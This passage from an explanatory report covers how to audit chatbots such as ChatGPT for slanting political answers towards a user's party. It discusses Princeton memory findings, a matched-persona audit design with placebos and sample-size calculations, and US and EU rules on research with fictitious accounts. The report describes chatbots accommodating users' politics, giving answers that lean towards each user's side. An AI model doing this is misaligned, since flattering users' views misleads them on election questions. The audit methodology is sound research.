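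The same average could also come from a tiny change in every answer or a large change in a few. The Princeton researchers give two examples of large changes. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to vote for in the Senate race. The answer scored -1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer scored -3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

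Both answers moved towards the user's party, but the Republican's became more balanced and the Democrat's became much less balanced. An audit that reports only movement towards the user would miss this difference. An average shift across both parties also doesn't show whether the shift was larger for one party. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, an average of 0.10 could mean 0.10 for everyone, or 0.05 for Democrats and 0.15 for Republicans.

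The judges found that ChatGPT told people outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to the voting-advice questions. Both answers came with memory on, but that would happen a quarter of the time even if memory made no difference, so two cases are too few to show that memory was responsible.

The slant seems to come mainly from what the answers emphasised, because the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage from the post quoted in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026). Hagar found a clearer effect on sources, but those models were explicitly told the user's party immediately before the question.

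The Princeton team calls its analysis preliminary and warns that the numbers may change. The CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a repost from 18 November, has the same figures and again promises a more complete report. The team had not published that report by early December.

### What remains when memory is off

Turning memory off doesn't make a user anonymous. The Princeton researchers note that the model often still receives the person's full name, approximate location and data about how they use ChatGPT. A name can suggest gender, ethnicity or age, as it does on a résumé, and a location can suggest how people nearby vote.

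The memory-off answers may therefore already lean towards the user. Suppose a conservative Texan's location moves every answer 0.05 to the right and memory moves it another 0.10. The total accommodation is 0.15, but the comparison finds only 0.10 because location affects the answers in both settings. The Princeton audit measures only what memory adds to the other information. Total personalisation could be larger, or it could be smaller if location pushes answers away from the user's side, as it might for a Democrat in a conservative area.

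Memory also combines political information with other details, such as the user's job, health, family and writing style. If ChatGPT's memory records that a user runs a small business, an answer about tariffs may emphasise costs to small firms, whether or not ChatGPT has information about how that user votes. The audit therefore shows that people got answers closer to their own party's side, but it doesn't show why.

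Participants could also hide any part of an answer before sharing it, and a program removed sensitive information. These steps protect privacy, but answers that use memory are more likely to contain personal details. If participants hid sentences that connected the answer to their lives, the judges may have seen less accommodation than the participants did.

An auditor could estimate total personalisation by adding new accounts with no history and neutral names, and asking the same questions at the same time from the same states. Deleting an old account's memories would be less reliable. CJR reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in July 2025 that chatbots could sometimes recall memories that users had deleted.

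## A matched-persona chatbot audit worked through

The audit below, an illustration with imaginary scores, tests whether a chatbot app adapts its answers about American politics to the person asking. It uses invented users so that researchers can choose what each account's memory contains, which they can't do with real people's accounts in a field audit. The design must still separate the effect of politics from the effects of other differences between users.

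### Choosing what to measure

The auditor should first decide which quantity to measure, because each needs a different comparison. An auditor can measure baseline lean without personas, but must compare two users to measure accommodation and three to measure asymmetry, which also needs the most data. The imaginary audit mainly measures accommodation, separately for conservatives and liberals.

The questions come in mirrored pairs, such as "Why would a higher minimum wage help workers?" and "Why would a higher minimum wage hurt workers?" Every user asks both. Suppose the answers get these slant scores:

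| User | "Why would it help?" | "Why would it hurt?" |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | -0.6 | +0.1 |
| Conservative | -0.4 | +0.3 |

If the liberal had asked only the first question and the conservative only the second, the gap between them would have been 0.9. When both ask the same question, the gap is 0.2, so the other 0.7 comes from the difference in questions. Mirroring also keeps the average from shifting if a chatbot becomes more agreeable whenever a user mentions something personal, because its answers would move left on one question and right on the other.

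### Three strengths of cue

The audit conveys the user's politics in three ways, from blunt to subtle. Each has a placebo version that gives the chatbot about as much personal information but no political content.

| Cue | Conservative | Liberal | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated party | "I'm a registered Republican." | "I'm a registered Democrat." | "I'm a registered organ donor." |
| Indirect hint | "I had Ben Shapiro's podcast on this morning." | "I had Pod Save America on this morning." | "I had a gardening podcast on this morning." |
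| Past conversation | Seven messages arguing against stricter gun laws | Seven messages arguing for stricter gun laws | Seven messages arguing that laptops are better than tablets |

The user also argues in the placebo conversation, because some models give way to any user who argues. None of the test questions concern guns, the earlier subject, so the chatbot can't seem to accommodate the user merely by staying polite about it.

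A good placebo is hard to find because many hobbies and habits suggest a party. Hunting suggests a Republican, yoga suggests a Democrat, and even organ donation might hint at a party. The auditor should use several placebos and ask the model, in separate queries, to guess each placebo user's politics. A placebo is unsuitable if the guesses differ from those for a user who has given no information.

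The stated party and the hint go in the same message as the question, with memory off. The past conversation happens in an earlier chat with memory on, which is closer to real use but much more expensive. Each of these users needs a separate account, because memories are stored by account. The auditor also has to check what the app saved, since ChatGPT has stored liberal views more readily than conservative ones. Accounts whose views the app didn't save should stay in the main analysis, because dropping them would hide part of how the app treats people.

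### What each comparison isolates

Every question goes to five users: a liberal, a conservative, two identical placebo users and one who gives no cue.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| The two identical placebo users | Random variation, which is the noise floor |
| Placebo user and no-cue user | The effect of mentioning anything personal |
| Two wordings of the same cue | The effect of phrasing |
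| One user asking both mirrored questions | The effect of the question's slant |
| Conservative or liberal user and placebo user | Accommodation |
| Stated party and indirect hint | How much depends on an explicit label, which a chatbot may read as an instruction |
| Political and placebo past conversations | What political history adds to having any history |

Accommodation is now measured from the placebo user's score, S(P), instead of the no-cue score, S(N):

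D_R = S(R) - S(P) and D_L = S(P) - S(L)

This can change the result a lot. Suppose the no-cue user's answers average -0.40, the placebo users' -0.34, the liberal user's -0.42 and the conservative user's -0.20. Measured from the no-cue user, the answers move 0.20 towards the conservative and 0.02 towards the liberal, an asymmetry of 0.18. Measured from the placebo users, they move 0.14 towards the conservative and 0.08 towards the liberal, an asymmetry of only 0.06. The other 0.12 arises because any personal remark moves the answers slightly to the right.

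None of these comparisons separates a user's politics from the religion, region or age that the cue also suggests.

### How many users and questions

An audit that is too small will often miss a real effect. Auditors commonly aim for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the audit has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of pairs needed is

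n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d² = 7.84 × V / d²

where d is the effect, V is the variance of the difference between the two answers in a pair, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for the 5% level and 80% power.

The variance V is lower when the paired answers are more alike. If single answers have variance 1 and the two answers in a pair have correlation r, then V = 2(1 - r), so V is 1 when r = 0.5. If the two answers were to different questions, r would be near 0 and V near 2, and the auditor would need about twice as many pairs.

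The Princeton audit found that memory moved answers by about 0.10 standard deviations. With V = 1, detecting an effect that small takes 7.84/0.01 = 784 pairs. Detecting an effect of 1.0, which a bluntly stated party might produce, takes about eight pairs, though ten would be safer because the formula slightly underestimates the number needed in such small samples. An audit large enough to detect the effect of a stated party may therefore be far too small to detect the effect of a hint or a memory, so the auditor should base the sample size on the weakest cue.

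These numbers assume that each pair of users asks only one question. If each pair asks 20 questions and the differences within a pair have a correlation of 0.1 across questions, the auditor has to multiply the number of answer pairs by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, as with videos shown to the same TikTok account. The 784 answer pairs become about 2,274, which requires 114 pairs of users. With 100 questions each, the auditor would still need 86 pairs of users, and about 8,500 answer pairs.

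The required sample also depends on which quantity the audit measures. If a chatbot moves 0.10 towards each side, the gap between its answers to liberal and conservative users is 0.20, which is easier to detect than either shift alone. Asymmetry is harder to detect because its variance is three times that of the gap, if all the answers are equally correlated.

| Quantity | Size to detect | Sets of answers, one question per user | Sets of answers, 20 questions per user |
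|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between liberal and conservative users | 0.20 | 196 | 569 |
| Accommodation to one side | 0.10 | 784 | 2,274 |
| Asymmetry | 0.10 | 2,352 | 6,821 |

### Why repeating a question is not enough

It is tempting to reach 2,274 by asking a few questions over and over. Repetition averages out the chatbot's randomness, but a chatbot may also adapt more on some subjects than others, and more to some personas than others. The variance of the average effect is roughly

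u/U + q/Q + e/n

where U is the number of persona pairs, Q the number of different questions and n the total number of answer pairs. The variance due to personas is u, the variance due to questions is q, and e is the rest. Suppose these are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. To detect an effect of 0.10 with 80% power, the standard error has to be no more than 0.10/2.8, or about 0.036.

| Design | Persona pairs | Different questions | Answer pairs | Standard error |
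|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair repeats one question | 1 | 1 | 2,280 | 0.55 |
| Every pair asks the same 20 questions | 114 | 20 | 2,280 | 0.11 |
| Every pair asks 20 questions from a pool of 400 | 114 | 400 | 2,280 | 0.041 |
| The same, with more pairs | 175 | 400 | 3,500 | 0.036 |

The first three designs cost about the same, but the first provides almost no evidence about political questions in general. The second could support a claim about its own 20 questions, but not about others. Only the last design reaches the target, and it needs 200 mirrored pairs of questions and 175 personas that differ in wording and incidental details, such as the user's job and town. The liberal, conservative and placebo versions of each persona share those details. The audit should state in advance that the smallest asymmetry it could reliably detect with this sample is about 0.17.

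### Fixing the plan in advance

Before collecting any answers, the auditor should publish the questions, cues, sample size and main comparisons, along with rules for handling refusals and lost accounts. Three cue strengths and three measured quantities give nine possible tests. If the political cues had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 37%. Naming the main tests beforehand prevents the auditor from reporting only the significant ones.

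Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered their TikTok study near the end of data collection, before they analysed the data. This limited their freedom to choose an analysis that suited the results, but not their freedom to change the data collection. They had planned to collect data until after the January 2025 inauguration, but stronger bot detection stopped them after 11 November. An audit plan should therefore include what the researchers will do if the company blocks their accounts partway through.

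### Running the audit

The five versions of a question should reach the chatbot at the same time, so that news or a software update affects them all. For their comparison of apps and APIs, Wang, Baumann and colleagues wrote a program that waits until every browser session has selected the model, opened a new chat and entered the prompt, then submits all the prompts together. The team also used a single network and the same type of subscription for each company's accounts, and rotated trials among the accounts. In a persona audit, if a company has put one account in a test group, rotation keeps that from affecting only the conservative users.

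Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent at most 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the companies and triggering bot detection. At that rate, the imaginary audit's 17,500 answers for one strength of cue (175 personas, 20 questions and five users) would take about 15 days, and all three strengths would take about six weeks. The auditor should run the three strengths side by side. Otherwise, the effect of a chatbot update in the third week could be mistaken for the effect of stating a party rather than hinting at it.

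The past conversations alone would require 700 accounts, because each of the 175 personas has four versions with a history. An auditor who can't run that many could put the past conversation at the start of the same chat as the question. This would still test the effect of political history, but not the app's memory.

Apps seldom reveal which model version produced an answer. The auditor can record the displayed model name, the time, the settings and the subscription. The auditor can also ask the same ten questions every day, without a cue. A sudden change in those answers suggests an update. The judges then score all the answers in random order, without seeing the cue or the version of the persona.

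The published results should include the liberal, conservative, placebo and no-cue scores alongside any average, and break them down by cue and wording. Otherwise, a large shift for a few personas, such as those who say "I'm a proud Republican", could look like a small shift for all of them.

### American law on fictitious accounts

Running fictitious accounts or automating a browser may break a company's terms of service. In the United States, researchers have long worried that this could also be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Christian Sandvig, who helped set out the sock puppet method in 2014, challenged the act in court with other academics. They planned to give false information to job sites to test for racial and gender discrimination, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Sandvig v. Barr*.

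According to *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case summary by the ACLU of DC, which represented the researchers, the court held in 2018 that the act prohibited fictitious accounts on employment sites. In March 2020 the court changed its view, ruling that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the act. It dismissed the case as moot because the planned research was legal.

The decision protects researchers only partly, because it does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2020), and website owners can still sue people who break their terms, according to DisputeSoft. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone created fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. That policy doesn't affect civil claims under the act, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy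 to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. By the same reasoning, prosecution for a chatbot audit seems unlikely, but the company could close the accounts or sue.

### Is it ethical to deceive a chatbot company?

A sock puppet audit deceives the company, but it needn't involve any real user's data. Bekavac and Mayer used sock puppets although TikTok's and Meta's research terms restrict such collection, and they argue that the public interest can justify the conflict with those terms. If researchers could check a platform's official data only with the platform's own tools, they could never discover what those tools leave out. The argument also applies to chatbot companies that publish their own bias scores. It is strongest when no approved method would answer the question, and when the researchers use no more accounts and queries than they need. They should also opt out of training on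 the chats, where the app allows it, so that invented opinions don't influence a later model.

### European access rules and ChatGPT

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms and search engines. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers apply for internal data, while Article 40(12) gives a wider group access to data that is already "publicly accessible". Both are for research on systemic risks in the EU, including risks to elections. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, summarises the two routes in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

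The European Commission has interpreted the second route broadly. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that the Commission considers a contractual ban on scraping by eligible researchers incompatible with Article 40(12). Eligible researchers don't need a university post or an EU address, but they must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promise to change its terms. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) explains that X promised only to stop forbidding scraping by contract. X didn't grant a positive right to scrape, and it could still try to block researchers by technical means.

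On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT is a "very large online search engine" under the act. The additional duties for such services will apply to ChatGPT by January 2027, so auditors can't yet rely on them in early December 2026.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties will cover. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, but many chats involve no web search, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They argue that the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. They also expect Article 40(12) to cover whatever is publicly accessible in ChatGPT's interface.

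However, the act doesn't define "publicly accessible", and it's unclear whether a chatbot's answers qualify. Anyone can ask ChatGPT about the minimum wage, but only one user sees a given answer, which may draw on what ChatGPT has stored about that user. In Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025), the legal scholar Daphne Keller argues for a broad definition, under which posts would not automatically be off limits because they require a login that anyone can obtain. Her definition would help address the account requirement, but it doesn't settle whether a personalised answer is public or whether researchers may open accounts for fictitious people.

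The imaginary audit's focus on American parties is another difficulty. Marsh and Seiling report that the Commission allows researchers to look beyond Europe when this helps explain risks in the EU. An audit of American politics alone might not qualify, but one that compared American and European elections might.

The act could eventually make such audits easier to design. Article 38 requires services to offer at least one recommendation option that isn't based on profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, argues that ChatGPT's memory should count as profiling, so turning memory off and using a temporary chat might meet the requirement. Yet ChatGPT would still use whatever the person reveals during the chat, including their politics. Giving the imaginary audit's indirect hint with memory off would show how much such information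 changes the answers.
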